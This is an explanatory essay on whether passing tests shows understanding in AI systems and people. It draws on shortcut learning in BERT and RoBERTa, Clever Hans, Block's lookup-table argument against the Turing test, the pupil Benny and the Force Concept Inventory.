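# Do passed tests and peer review show understanding? Outcome and process in the evaluation of AI systems

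## What a passed test says about how it was passed

Most evaluations of what AI systems can do rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of right answers. Developers and journalists often take a high score as a sign that the system understands the subject. Teachers make the same inference about pupils who pass exams, engineers about programs that pass their checks, and scientists about papers that pass peer review.

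Inferring understanding from a test score can go wrong because the score records only the result, not how it came about. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes an ordinary case in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). A student who has memorised a textbook problem and its solution gets that problem right but cannot do a slightly different version. Anyone who sees only the right answer cannot tell this student from one who understands the principle.

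### The argument in steps

The argument that a pass is weak evidence of understanding runs as follows.

1. A test covers a sample. It scores results on a limited number of the cases that the ability should cover.
2. Different processes can produce the same results on that sample.
3. Outside the sample, those processes give different results on at least some cases.
4. A pass alone therefore does not settle which process was at work, or what will happen on other cases.

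Researchers tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A 2019 study, described in *Representation in large language models* (2025), found that BERT relied partly on word overlap, treating a sentence as implying any other sentence built from the same words. That rule gives many right answers. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer before lunch" does imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". But the rule also wrongly treats it as implying "The lawyer thanked the judge". A shortcut is a method like this, which works on the test but fails on other cases the ability should cover. People use shortcuts too. A pupil called Benny passed his mathematics tests with wrong rules.

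Few people dispute the first two steps, since any finite list of answers fits many procedures. The argument depends on step 3, and on whether a rival process is likely in practice. An examiner needs a reason to think that somebody is using a rival process, because a philosopher can always invent an odd procedure that fits the answers. Even if the argument succeeds, the system may understand perfectly well.

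### Terms

A driving licence supplies an everyday example for each term that the argument needs.

An outcome test scores only the final product, such as an answer, a patch to a program, a paper or the state in which a task ends. The written theory test for a driving licence is an outcome test, because a machine counts the correct ticks. Process evidence is information about how a result came about, from interviews, written reasoning, action logs, internal computation or development records. A driving examiner gathers it when she notes whether the learner looked in the mirror before turning. Schools gather it too. A presentation from NAGB, which sets policy for the US national school assessments, lists "show your work" and think-aloud sessions, and suggests asking test takers what they are doing and why. Padilla and Benítez found that the American testing profession's joint standards first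 included individual response processes in 1985, as part of the evidence for construct validity, and explicitly recognised them as a source of validity evidence only in 1999.

Understanding has no agreed definition; Mitchell recalls a philosopher's talk that divided it into 25 types. A workable definition is grasping a subject well enough to give right answers across the cases it covers, for reasons that bear on those cases. For example, a learner driver who understands braking leaves a longer gap in rain because wet tyres grip less, and will do the same on wet leaves even though no test question mentioned them.

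Performance is what a system does on a test, and competence is the general ability that the test should reveal. Someone can pass without competence, like a learner who bought the answer sheet, or fail despite having it, like a good driver who freezes when the examiner gets in. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that AI researchers apply the distinction almost entirely to successes and treat failures as showing a lack of competence. In one of their examples, some language models do poorly when a prompt asks which of two sentences is better, yet assign the higher probability to the grammatical one when researchers measure the probabilities directly. The prompt adds a demand unrelated to grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against reading human traits into a model too easily and against dismissing an ability because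 it takes an unfamiliar form.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A theory exam full of tangled sentences, for example, partly measures reading. The classic account, Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), recommended watching people as they take a test, because a low mathematics score has to be interpreted differently if pupils often misread the questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks for construct validity. Some benchmark papers now limit their own claims accordingly. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) has "understanding" in its title but argues that its scores reflect performance and not underlying competence.

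Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people or systems optimise for it. A driving school that drills the few routes near the test centre raises its pass rate without producing better drivers. Cronbach and Meehl describe a way to detect this problem in schools, which they took from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. The test still measures intellectual functioning if coaching improves both test scores and schoolwork, but measures it badly if coaching improves only the scores.

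### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes "weak evidence" precise. Suppose that a system either understands the subject (U) or uses a shortcut (S). Then

P(U | pass) = P(pass | U) × P(U) / [P(pass | U) × P(U) + P(pass | S) × P(S)].

A pass is evidence of understanding only to the extent that a system that understands is more likely to pass than one that uses a shortcut. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that a system understands and a 50% chance that it uses a shortcut. She gives it a test that 95% of systems with understanding pass and 60% of systems with a shortcut pass. If it passes, she should raise her estimate that it understands to (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5), or about 61%. A fail would have changed her estimate far more, lowering it to about 11%.

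Only the ratio of the two pass rates matters, and here it is about 1.6. A harder test that halves both rates leaves the examiner's confidence at 61%. A test of the same difficulty that only 5% of shortcut users pass would raise it to 95%. Adding more questions of the same kind helps less than it seems to, because a shortcut that works on the first question will probably work on the next. If the format causes half the people who understand to fail, the ratio falls below one and a pass becomes slight evidence that the person used the shortcut.

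P(pass | S) is hard to estimate. One way is to remove whatever the ability needs from the test and count how many answers are still right. Mitchell describes an AI system that did well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers and could still answer them when researchers withheld the diagrams. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, describes work on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the solver must work out which of two things a pronoun refers to. RoBERTa had scored above 80% in some cases. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered the sentences until they made no sense, and RoBERTa still picked the expected answer at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because it could get some answers from associations between words.

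Memorisation can raise the shortcut's pass rate close to that of understanding. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a model tested on a benchmark from its own training data with a student who received the exam questions beforehand. It also describes scores as a mixture of memorisation, generalisation and surface patterns. The choice between U and S is therefore a simplification, since a real system may understand some items and guess on others.

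### Four reasons to care about the method

Whether a result is enough on its own depends on why someone wants to know how it came about.

The usual reason to ask how a system passed a test is to predict how it will do in untested cases where somebody will rely on it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a test which correlates with sweating palms after a failed exam can predict sweating palms without any theory. But a counsellor who must forecast behaviour in a new situation needs some idea of the trait behind the score. A test result is enough for prediction when future cases resemble the tested ones, as they do for a machine that sorts the same kinds of coins every day.

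Some rules apply to the method used to reach a result. An accountant may not invent a receipt to balance the books, even if the total happens to be right. No number of good results would make up for this, because the breach is in the steps.

How work was produced also matters when someone is awarding credit for it. If a pupil copies an excellent essay, the essay is still excellent, but the mark should go to whoever wrote it. This issue does not arise when nobody is awarding anything, as when a plumber looks up how to repair a boiler and the householder does not mind because the boiler works.

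Explanation concerns what other people can learn. Mitchell recalled to Quanta Magazine that she once asked a conference panel on AI in science whether the technology would contribute to human understanding of the world, and the answer was "Why should we care about that?" A reliable forecast is enough for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but a meteorologist who wants to know why the storm formed also needs an explanation. That explanation may not need to describe how the forecast was made. A teacher can explain a theorem very differently from how its discoverer arrived at it. Similarly, a sound explanation from an AI system can help people learn and still be useless as evidence of how the system works.

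### Clever Hans

The standard illustration is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, reading and music by tapping a hoof. He could do this for strangers in von Osten's absence, which seemed to rule out fraud. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no tricks. Many people concluded that the commission had certified that Hans could think, but one of its members, the psychologist Carl Stumpf, later explained that it had examined only whether the questioners were helping on purpose.

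Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst then settled the question with experiments, which he reports in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). He showed the horse number cards, sometimes without anyone present being able to see them. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the answer and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For sums, he was right in 29 of 31 trials and 3 of 31, respectively. Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders, and the horse was right in 89% of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6% when he could not.

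Pfungst found the cue by watching the questioners. They bent slightly forward after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads with a tiny, involuntary jerk, and he stopped. Pfungst notes that Hans still stopped on time when a questioner turned his back, though later retellings, including Mitchell's, often place the cue in the face.

Harder sums would never have exposed Hans, because he could answer anything that his questioner could. Pfungst exposed him with another outcome test, counting right answers when the cards were hidden. Bayes' rule shows why the change mattered. Suppose that a horse able to read numbers would have scored 98% in both conditions. In the ordinary demonstration the shortcut also scored 98%, so a right answer was no evidence that Hans could read numbers. With hidden cards the shortcut scored 8%, so a single right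 answer would have raised the probability that he could read them from 50% to about 92%.

The hidden cards showed that Hans could not read numbers, but not what he was doing instead. Once Pfungst knew the mechanism, he could predict behaviour that nobody could have guessed from the earlier scores. For example, he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20 times.

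### The case for better tests

A serious opposing view is that understanding may be nothing more than reliable success over a wide enough range of cases. On this view, a shortcut is by definition a method that fails somewhere in that range, so a test that covers the range will expose it, and a bad test can be fixed by designing a better one. The psychologist Anne Anastasi held something close to this about human testing. She wrote of "the will-o'-the-wisp of psychological processes which are distinct from performance", and thought that a test could be said to measure only a specific criterion. Cronbach and Meehl replied that such processes are elusive but that inferring them from a pattern of correlations is ordinary induction. The two sides disagreed less than this suggests, since most of those correlations were between results.

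The record of AI testing partly supports this view. After researchers found the shortcuts in the Winograd test, others released WinoGrande, with more than 43,000 sentences and an algorithm to filter out telltale associations. More recently, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models tasks in invented languages, which proved hard for them. One of the models, the open model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, had scored 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper concludes that checking answers against a key is not enough, but a new set of tasks revealed the weakness.

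Millière and Rathkopf offer defenders of outcome tests a good criterion: competence depends on how general a model's method is, not on whether it resembles human thought. They argue that a model that has learned a general algorithm for addition is competent at addition, even if people add in another way. A giant table of memorised sums is not competent, because it cannot handle sums outside the table. They still want researchers to look inside the model, which they consider the most direct way to find out whether something irrelevant caused a failure.

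The weak spot in the definition is the phrase "wide enough". Nobody can test every case, and choosing good variations usually starts with a guess about the process. Pfungst hid the cards from the questioner because he suspected that the questioner affected the answers. Improving outcome tests therefore tends to involve curiosity about process, which a defender of outcome tests can accept without giving up the definition. The definition is also mainly useful for prediction. It is little help to an employer whose rules forbid certain methods, or to a teacher deciding who earned the mark.

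People who agree that a system has passed a test can still disagree about what the pass shows. In the Turing test, the best-known behavioural test of intelligence, a judge exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people who believe language models have passed the test infer that the models are intelligent, while others deny that the models are intelligent. Those who deny it can appeal to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that would pass such a test by looking up every reply in a table.

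## A lookup table that passes a conversation test

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?" A machine passes if a judge cannot reliably tell it from a person.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a lookup table to show that passing a conversation test is not enough for intelligence. Clever Hans failed as soon as Pfungst hid the cards from the questioner, but a machine using Block's table would reply sensibly to every question a judge could fit into the test and still have no intelligence.

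### The definition under attack

Block wanted to refute the best version of Turing's test, so he began by repairing it. One problem was that judges can mistake a simple program for an intelligent one. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines, now known as ELIZA, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program ranked "father" above "everybody" and asked what else came to mind about the father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

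So Block dropped the judge and considered instead the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. This includes questions that nobody happens to ask, which rules out a lucky pass. Because the claim is about capacity, it also allows for an intelligent person who is paralysed or pretends to be stupid. Block granted, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define "sensible" without circularity.

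He defended psychologism against this claim. Psychologism is the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. If it is true, one system could be intelligent and another not, even if they always behaved the same way and would have done so whatever they were asked.

### How the machine works

Suppose the test lasts an hour. English has a finite number of words, and a typist can type only so many in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which everything one party says is sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine a specific person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, and write down what she might say.

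During the test the machine only searches. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on until the hour is up. A smaller version stores a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge could say at each point.

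This machine has the capacity the definition requires, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies because somebody else thought of them. However, the person at the other end of a radio hears the questions, while the machine's programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything.

Block accepts that intelligent beings could think very differently from people. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but turn out to have quite different psychological mechanisms. He says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing disqualifies a system from being intelligent, and Block thinks that searching a list does. He admits that he cannot say much about the "richness" that the list lacks.

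### Block's replies to objections

One objection is that any computer's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. Block disagrees, because a machine that could learn and solve problems would produce replies of its own, just as children have their own intelligence although their parents helped to form it. By contrast, if the table produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation. Block adds in a footnote that the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident, because it does so little processing.

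Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about how a system works internally. He answers with the example of Jones, a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. Anyone who learns this stops taking the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence, without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

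Critics can also object that the table works only for tests of a fixed length. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

The longest-lasting objection concerns the table's size. Block estimates that an hour's test might involve 100 sentences, each one of perhaps 10^15 meaningful possibilities, which makes 10^1500 conversations. He thinks the size does not matter because the claim he is attacking is about what intelligence is, and a single logically possible counterexample refutes such a claim, even if nobody could ever build it.

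The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it avoids this explosive growth. Block thinks the amendment concedes the argument, because it puts a condition on the processing. He also thinks it fails, because some version of his machine might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and human beings might not qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether.

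### Counting the conversations

Suppose that the judge types 500 characters, or about 100 words, using only the 26 letters and a space. The number of possible strings is

27^500 ≈ 10^716.

Most of these are gibberish. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries only about one bit of information per character, as much as the toss of a coin, because the preceding text gives away most of what comes next. On that estimate the number of sensible strings is about

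2^500 ≈ 10^150.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A table that stored one reply on every atom would cover one sensible string in 10^70. The actual coverage would be even lower, since a judge may type gibberish and the table would need Aunt Bertha's reactions to that too. Judges do not choose evenly among the possible strings, so a modest table could handle the usual greetings, but it would soon lack a reply once the judge moved on to something less common.

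Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, used this kind of count to work out how long a test has to be. He assumed that the universe can store at most 10^200 bits, a deliberately high figure. Each extra character roughly doubles the table, so the table exceeds this limit after about 670 characters, which take less than a minute to say aloud. If the universe could store 10^1200 bits, the judge would still need only about 4,000 characters. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, also allowed for communication time. His blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the result that a memorising machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds. A one-terabyte disk holds only 8 × 10^12 bits, so by the same calculation a table stored on it would fail after about 43 characters, the length of one short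 question.

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, got a far larger number by letting the judge type any string of common words, meaningful or not, up to 500 characters per turn. Over about 50 exchanges, the number of branches has more than 17,000 digits.

These figures show that no machine can store a reply to everything, but one could still pass a single conversation by having memorised it. To address this, Shieber uses an idea from computer science called an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another by answering random challenges. For example, someone who claims to taste the difference between two colas can have a friend toss a coin to decide which one to pour into each cup. A guesser would name all 20 cups correctly about once in a million attempts. The friend can make the chance of error as small as she likes by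 pouring more cups, though it never reaches zero.

Shieber treats conversations like the cups. Suppose that a machine gives sensible replies in at least 75% of k conversations that the judge has chosen at random. If it could really handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the probability of its doing so well would be less than

e^(−k/16).

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The judge can therefore be confident that the machine could handle at least half of all conversations, including those that never took place. A table would need an impossible amount of storage to do that, so the machine is not using one.

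Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible, and claims only to have answered this one argument against Turing's test. Whether he has depends on what the test is for. If it is meant to define intelligence, Block's counterexample still refutes it, however large the table. But McDermott quotes the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who point out that Turing never offered a definition and needed his claim to hold only in the actual world. An examiner testing a real machine also needs the test to work only in the actual world, so she can ignore a lookup table too large to fit in the universe.

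### Whether the table would be unintelligent

Almost everyone who hears of the table agrees with Block that it would not be intelligent, but McDermott does not think this is obvious. He first asks where the table could have come from. If people had written all the replies, the judge would in effect be talking to those people after a delay, which is against the rules. McDermott therefore starts with a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind and is, by assumption, as intelligent as she is.

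Software that optimises programs often replaces a repeated step with longer code that writes out each repetition. McDermott shows that one could keep applying such changes to the model, working out in advance how it would respond to every possible input, until it became an enormous list of if-then rules equivalent to Block's table. None of these changes affects what the program does, and McDermott sees no point in the series at which its intelligence would disappear.

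The argument is weaker than it looks, because small changes can add up to a real difference even if no single change makes it, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Block could also say that the thinking happened while the optimiser was working through the conversations, and that none happens during the test. However, McDermott shows that "it only looks things up" is an incomplete description of such a table. Two tables with the same entries could have very different histories, and people who disagree about whether the history matters are already arguing about process.

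### Cheap methods that need no table

A machine that is not a lookup table could still pass the test without understanding. The counting argument rules out a table only because a table would have to store an enormous number of conversations. Block suggested a hybrid machine that combined a relatively small number of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's, and thought it might do as well as most people.

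McDermott gives an example of a trick that shrinks the table. If a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to recall the name, a pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program that stores the name in memory needs only one. But McDermott doubts that anyone could shrink the table enough this way without doing serious research on language and reasoning, and he notes that the chatbots of his day were easy to expose. That judgement was about the programs people had written by 2013. The count of branches in the table does not limit what a compact program full of tricks could do.

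For some tasks, ruling out a lookup table shows much more about how the answers are produced than it does for conversation. In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque replaces conversation with adding twenty ten-digit numbers. A table of all the sums would need 10^200 entries, whereas the method children learn at school fits on a page. Levesque argues that nobody could produce the right answers without the appropriate mental qualities. His case is persuasive because every compact method that always gives the right sum is a way of adding. Nobody knows what all the compact methods for producing good conversation would be.

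Some people think compactness is enough to show understanding, even in conversation. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes an argument that critics made against the philosopher John Searle, whose thought experiment was meant to show that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. Like Block, these critics thought that a giant table would not understand its replies. But they argued that a small, efficient program that passed would have to represent abstract concepts, learn and reason, since nothing else would explain how it passed with so little memory and computation. Aaronson found this "extremely interesting" but was reluctant to endorse it, because it would make a program's efficiency decide whether it is conscious. He also noted that mathematicians had little hope of proving how much time or memory a program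 needs to pass the test. The argument is therefore an inference to the best explanation, and it could fail if someone found another way for a small, efficient program to pass.

### When a pass rules a method out

A judge can use an outcome test to prove that a system did not use a particular method, without looking inside the machine. This works if the method needs more resources as the number of possible questions grows, and the system does not have enough of them. Lookup is such a method. In terms of Bayes' rule, as a conversation gets longer, a lookup table's probability of passing falls towards zero, while that of a person who understands stays about the same.

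The system must also work alone. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes part in two Turing tests at once and sends each judge's messages to the other judge, as Jones did with his chess moves. The program stores almost nothing, but each judge has a sensible conversation.

The most important condition for AI benchmarks is that nobody can foresee the questions. Suppose a benchmark has 500 published questions with four options each. There are 4^500, or about 10^301, ways to fill in the answer sheet, so guessing is hopeless. But a system that has the answer key needs to store only one of those sheets. Each answer takes two bits, so the whole key fits in 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. Making the questions harder would not make the key any longer. A lookup table for this benchmark has to cover only 500 questions, whereas one for a conversation has to cover 10^150 things that the judge might say.

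A short test can resist memorisation if the examiner draws new questions from a large enough pool. A system that has memorised the answers to half the pool and guesses the rest will get each four-option question right with a probability of 62.5%, and will get 20 random questions all right about once in 12,000 attempts. A single ingenious question is a weaker defence. A commenter on *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observed that if a judge can think of a decisive question, the machine's designer can think of it too and add the answer.

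Even when test questions are well chosen, only the person who chose them can be fully assured by the answers. Shieber compares everyone else to the audience at a "cooked demo", where the presenter asks only what the program can handle. The transcript of a cooked demo can look exactly like that of an honest test, so anyone who reads it afterwards has to trust whoever asked the questions.

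## Benny, the pupil who passed his mathematics tests with wrong rules

Block's machine that passes a test without understanding is imaginary, but some real pupils do the same. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes the best known of them, a twelve-year-old given the pseudonym Benny. Stanley Erlwanger, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, was visiting a sixth-grade class to help pupils who had trouble with mathematics. Benny did not seem to be one of them, since his teacher considered him one of her best pupils and he was in a small group that had completed more units than the rest of the class.

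### How the school tested him

The class used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme Benny had followed since second grade. IPI divided mathematics into a long sequence of narrow objectives. Each pupil worked through printed exercises alone and took tests before, during and after each unit. Pupils who scored below the pass mark of 80 to 85% did more exercises on the items they had missed and then retook the test (Leatham and Winiecke, 2014, *The case of the Case of Benny*).

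An aide marked the papers against a key that gave one correct answer per question, then handed them straight back to the pupil. The teacher would learn of a problem only if Benny brought it to her, and he usually went to her just for a test, a new assignment or help. She assumed that nobody could get so far in such a carefully ordered programme without understanding the earlier work.

### Benny's rules

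To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top number to the bottom number and put in a decimal point. So 2/10 became 1.2, because 2 and 10 make 12. By the same rule, 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 all became 1.5. Benny knew that his rule gave the same decimal for many fractions and saw nothing wrong with that. When he turned decimals into fractions, he thought .5 could be 3/2, 2/3 or any other fraction whose top and bottom numbers added up to 5.

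To add or multiply decimals, Benny treated the digits as whole numbers and then gave the answer as many decimal places as the numbers in the question had in total. This rule correctly gave .7 × .5 = .35, but it also gave the wrong answers .3 + .4 = .07 and 4 + 1.6 = 2.0.

Benny could explain all these methods and used them consistently, so he was not guessing. He told Erlwanger that "in fractions we have 100 different kinds of rules", and thought someone very smart had spent about 50 years inventing them. He also thought the answer to a sum depended on how it was written. To him, 2 + .3 was .5 in decimals, 2.3 in pictures and 2 3/10 in fractions.

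Benny had a sensible reason for this belief. He knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are equal, but if he wrote 2/4 where the key had 1/2, the aide marked it wrong. He concluded that the key listed only one of several right answers. After that, he took a cross on his paper to mean that he had written a right answer in the wrong form, not that he had made a mistake, and he looked for the form used in the key. When Erlwanger suggested that this was like a game, Benny agreed with some feeling that it was "like a wild goose chase".

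Benny passed partly by looking for patterns in the correct answers. When he scored below 80%, he quickly changed his own answers to fit the pattern he found. If he had six out of ten right, he needed to fix only two more to pass. The exercises also contained patterns he could copy. One set began with a completed example in dotted numerals, which Benny traced before rapidly filling in the rest.

The interviews revealed the rules and, more importantly, why Benny kept them. At first, Erlwanger took care not to teach him or hint at which answers were correct. Later he tried to help, in 45-minute sessions twice a week for eight weeks. When he returned five weeks later, Benny could write 29/10 as 2.9 and 8/100 as .08, but he still thought that .3 + .4 was .07. He also said that 3/10 + 4/10 was 7/10, and that both answers were right because only one of the sums had decimals.

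### Was the test at fault, or only the questions?

Erlwanger does not go through Benny's test papers item by item, so nobody can say how many marks came from rules that happened to work and how many from trying answers until one matched the answer key. An invented test shows how well he could score with one rule. Its first three questions and last two come from the interviews.

| Question | Benny's rule gives | Correct answer |
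|---|---|---|
| .7 × .5 | .35 | .35 |
| 8 × .4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| .2 × .3 × .4 | .024 | .024 |
| .6 × .9 | .54 | .54 |
| 1.2 × .3 | .36 | .36 |
| 3 × .7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2.1 × .4 | .84 | .84 |
| .11 × 5 | .55 | .55 |
| .3 + .4 | .07 | .7 |
| 4 + 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.6 |

Benny would score 80% and pass. If the examiner replaced three of the multiplications with additions, he would score 50% and fail.

A little algebra shows why. Write the two numbers as a/10^m and b/10^n, where m and n are their decimal places. For multiplication, the correct answer is ab/10^(m+n), which is exactly what Benny's rule gives. For addition, his rule gives

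(a + b) / 10^(m+n),

but the correct answer is

(a × 10^n + b × 10^m) / 10^(m+n).

For positive numbers these are equal only if m and n are both zero, which means there are no decimals. The rule therefore gives the right answer to every multiplication and a wrong answer to every addition of decimals, so Benny's score is the share of multiplications on the test.

A better outcome test would have exposed Benny's wrong rules without anyone asking him how he worked. It would have mixed the two operations, required a pass in each, and used new questions for every retest so that he could not repair his old answers. An answer key that accepted 2/4 as well as 1/2 would also have helped, because he would have had no grounds for thinking that his answers were marked wrong only for their form.

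The teacher could not have learned from the better test what to do next. A pupil who writes .07 may have slipped, may never have learned to add decimals, or may believe, as Benny did, that .07 and 7/10 are both right. More practice would probably help in the first two cases, but it had not helped Benny, who took each correction as further proof that answers come in different forms. Working with a tape measure did unsettle him. He was 157.5 cm tall and his friend was 145.5 cm, so he knew that their heights added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30.

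### How much one pupil can prove

Benny's case is a counterexample that refutes his teacher's assumption, but it does not show how many pupils are like him. Erlwanger called for research on pupils of other backgrounds and abilities. He blamed IPI's reliance on tests and solitary work, but a study of one boy cannot separate the programme's effect from the boy's own habits.

Educational researchers have nevertheless relied heavily on the case. Leatham and Winiecke found 311 separate references to it in 253 publications. About a quarter of the references were made to argue that correct answers do not imply understanding, and 36% to show that pupils form their own conceptions of mathematics. Some publications got details wrong or claimed more than Erlwanger had.

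In 1973 Erlwanger wrote of Benny's "misconceptions". In the longer versions of 1974 and 1975 he dropped that word, along with "error" and "lack of understanding", because these terms express an adult's view of the child's work and he wanted to describe the child's own thinking. That is a reasonable rule for an interviewer, who will learn more by asking how Benny got .07 than by correcting it, but an examiner still has to mark the answer wrong.

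### Physics students who could do the calculations

Physics teachers have much better evidence of how common the problem is. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) presents a multiple-choice test of whether students understand force as Newton did. The questions involve almost no calculation. Each offers the Newtonian answer alongside wrong answers that match everyday beliefs, such as that a moving object carries a supply of force that gradually runs out. The test covers 28 such beliefs, which researchers had identified in earlier studies and interviews. Physics professors tended to think the questions were too trivial to be informative until they saw how their own students did.

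More than 1,500 high-school students and 500 university students took the Force Concept Inventory, on which blind guessing would give a score of about 20%. In regular high-school physics classes in Arizona, the average among 612 students rose from 27% before the course to 48% after it. At Arizona State University, a course for science and engineering students raised the average from 52% to 63%. Hestenes and his co-authors regarded 80% as the threshold for thinking in Newtonian terms, and the 186 students in Harvard's regular course averaged 77% at the end. Students with middling scores on the inventory could still do well on ordinary physics exams and get good grades.

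Eric Mazur, who taught introductory physics at Harvard, had read earlier work by Hestenes and doubted that it applied to his students. In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) recalls giving them the predecessor of the inventory. One student asked whether Mazur wanted the answers he had taught them or the ones they believed.

Mazur then put pairs of questions on the same topic into his exams. In one question on a 1991 midterm, students had to say what would happen to the brightness, current, voltage and power in a circuit of three identical bulbs in series with a battery when a switch was closed, letting the current bypass one bulb. In another, they had to set up and solve two equations for a circuit with numerical values. Most physicists would call the first question easy and the second harder, but the students averaged 4.9 out of 10 on the first and 6.9 on the second. About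 39% did substantially worse on the bulbs than on the equations, and only 9% did the reverse. Several students got full marks for the equations and nothing for the bulbs. Over 40% of the class thought that closing the switch would leave the current from the battery unchanged.

Mazur's students could follow a procedure to solve the equations, and for years he took this as a sign that they understood circuits. He found out otherwise by adding a second outcome test, without needing to interview them. This is a strong point in favour of the view that bad tests need only better questions.

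He responded by switching to what he called peer instruction, in which students answer a short conceptual question during the lecture, try to convince their neighbours, and answer again. His class averaged 78% on the Force Concept Inventory after conventional teaching in 1990. It averaged 85% in 1991, the first year of peer instruction, and 92% in 1997. Teaching to the inventory could explain that rise, so scores on an old conventional final exam are better evidence. The 1985 class averaged 62.7 on that exam, and the 1991 class averaged 69.4. This passes the check that Cronbach and Meehl took from Gulliksen, that good coaching should improve other work as well as the test score. But these were different students in different years, so some of the gain may have other causes.

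### What interviews added to the inventory

The Force Concept Inventory scores only the option a student ticks, so it is an outcome test. But its designers could not have written such tempting wrong answers without knowing how students reason. To check the finished questions, Gregg Swackhamer, one of the designers, asked 20 high-school students in interviews to explain their choices. Students who had the relevant Newtonian concept rarely picked a wrong answer, but students who lacked it fairly often picked the right answer for a wrong reason. The designers therefore advise treating a score as an upper limit on understanding, except perhaps above 80%.

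They could also see which questions were weak. In one about the combined effect of two forces, a student could reach the right answer by believing that the stronger force alone determines the result. They threw out two other questions because most people misread them.

A single answer is weak evidence of understanding, even when the question is good. In *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, Nathaniel Lasry and colleagues (2011) gave the inventory to 100 students twice within a week, with no teaching of mechanics in between, and 31% of the answers changed. Hestenes and colleagues had already warned against giving much weight to single items and suggested looking for a consistent pattern across the whole test. They also admitted that students can memorise the answers, and then the score no longer reflects any reasoning about force.

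Hestenes and his co-authors thought that a teacher who had learned the common misconceptions could stop interviewing students, because every new class would have the same ones. This works for physics students, who bring similar everyday experience to the subject, but it would work less well for someone like Benny, who had built his rules partly from the quirks of a particular answer key.

### How testing theory took up the problem

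Test theorists had worried about this long before Benny. In *Validity*, Bandalos (2018) traces how their idea of a good test changed. In the 1940s, many judged a test by how well its scores correlated with some other measure. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates". Benny's tests might have looked excellent by that standard, because their scores would have correlated with his progress through a programme full of similar tests. Other psychologists of the time objected that, for some purposes, a test's content and the thinking needed to answer it matter more than what it predicts.

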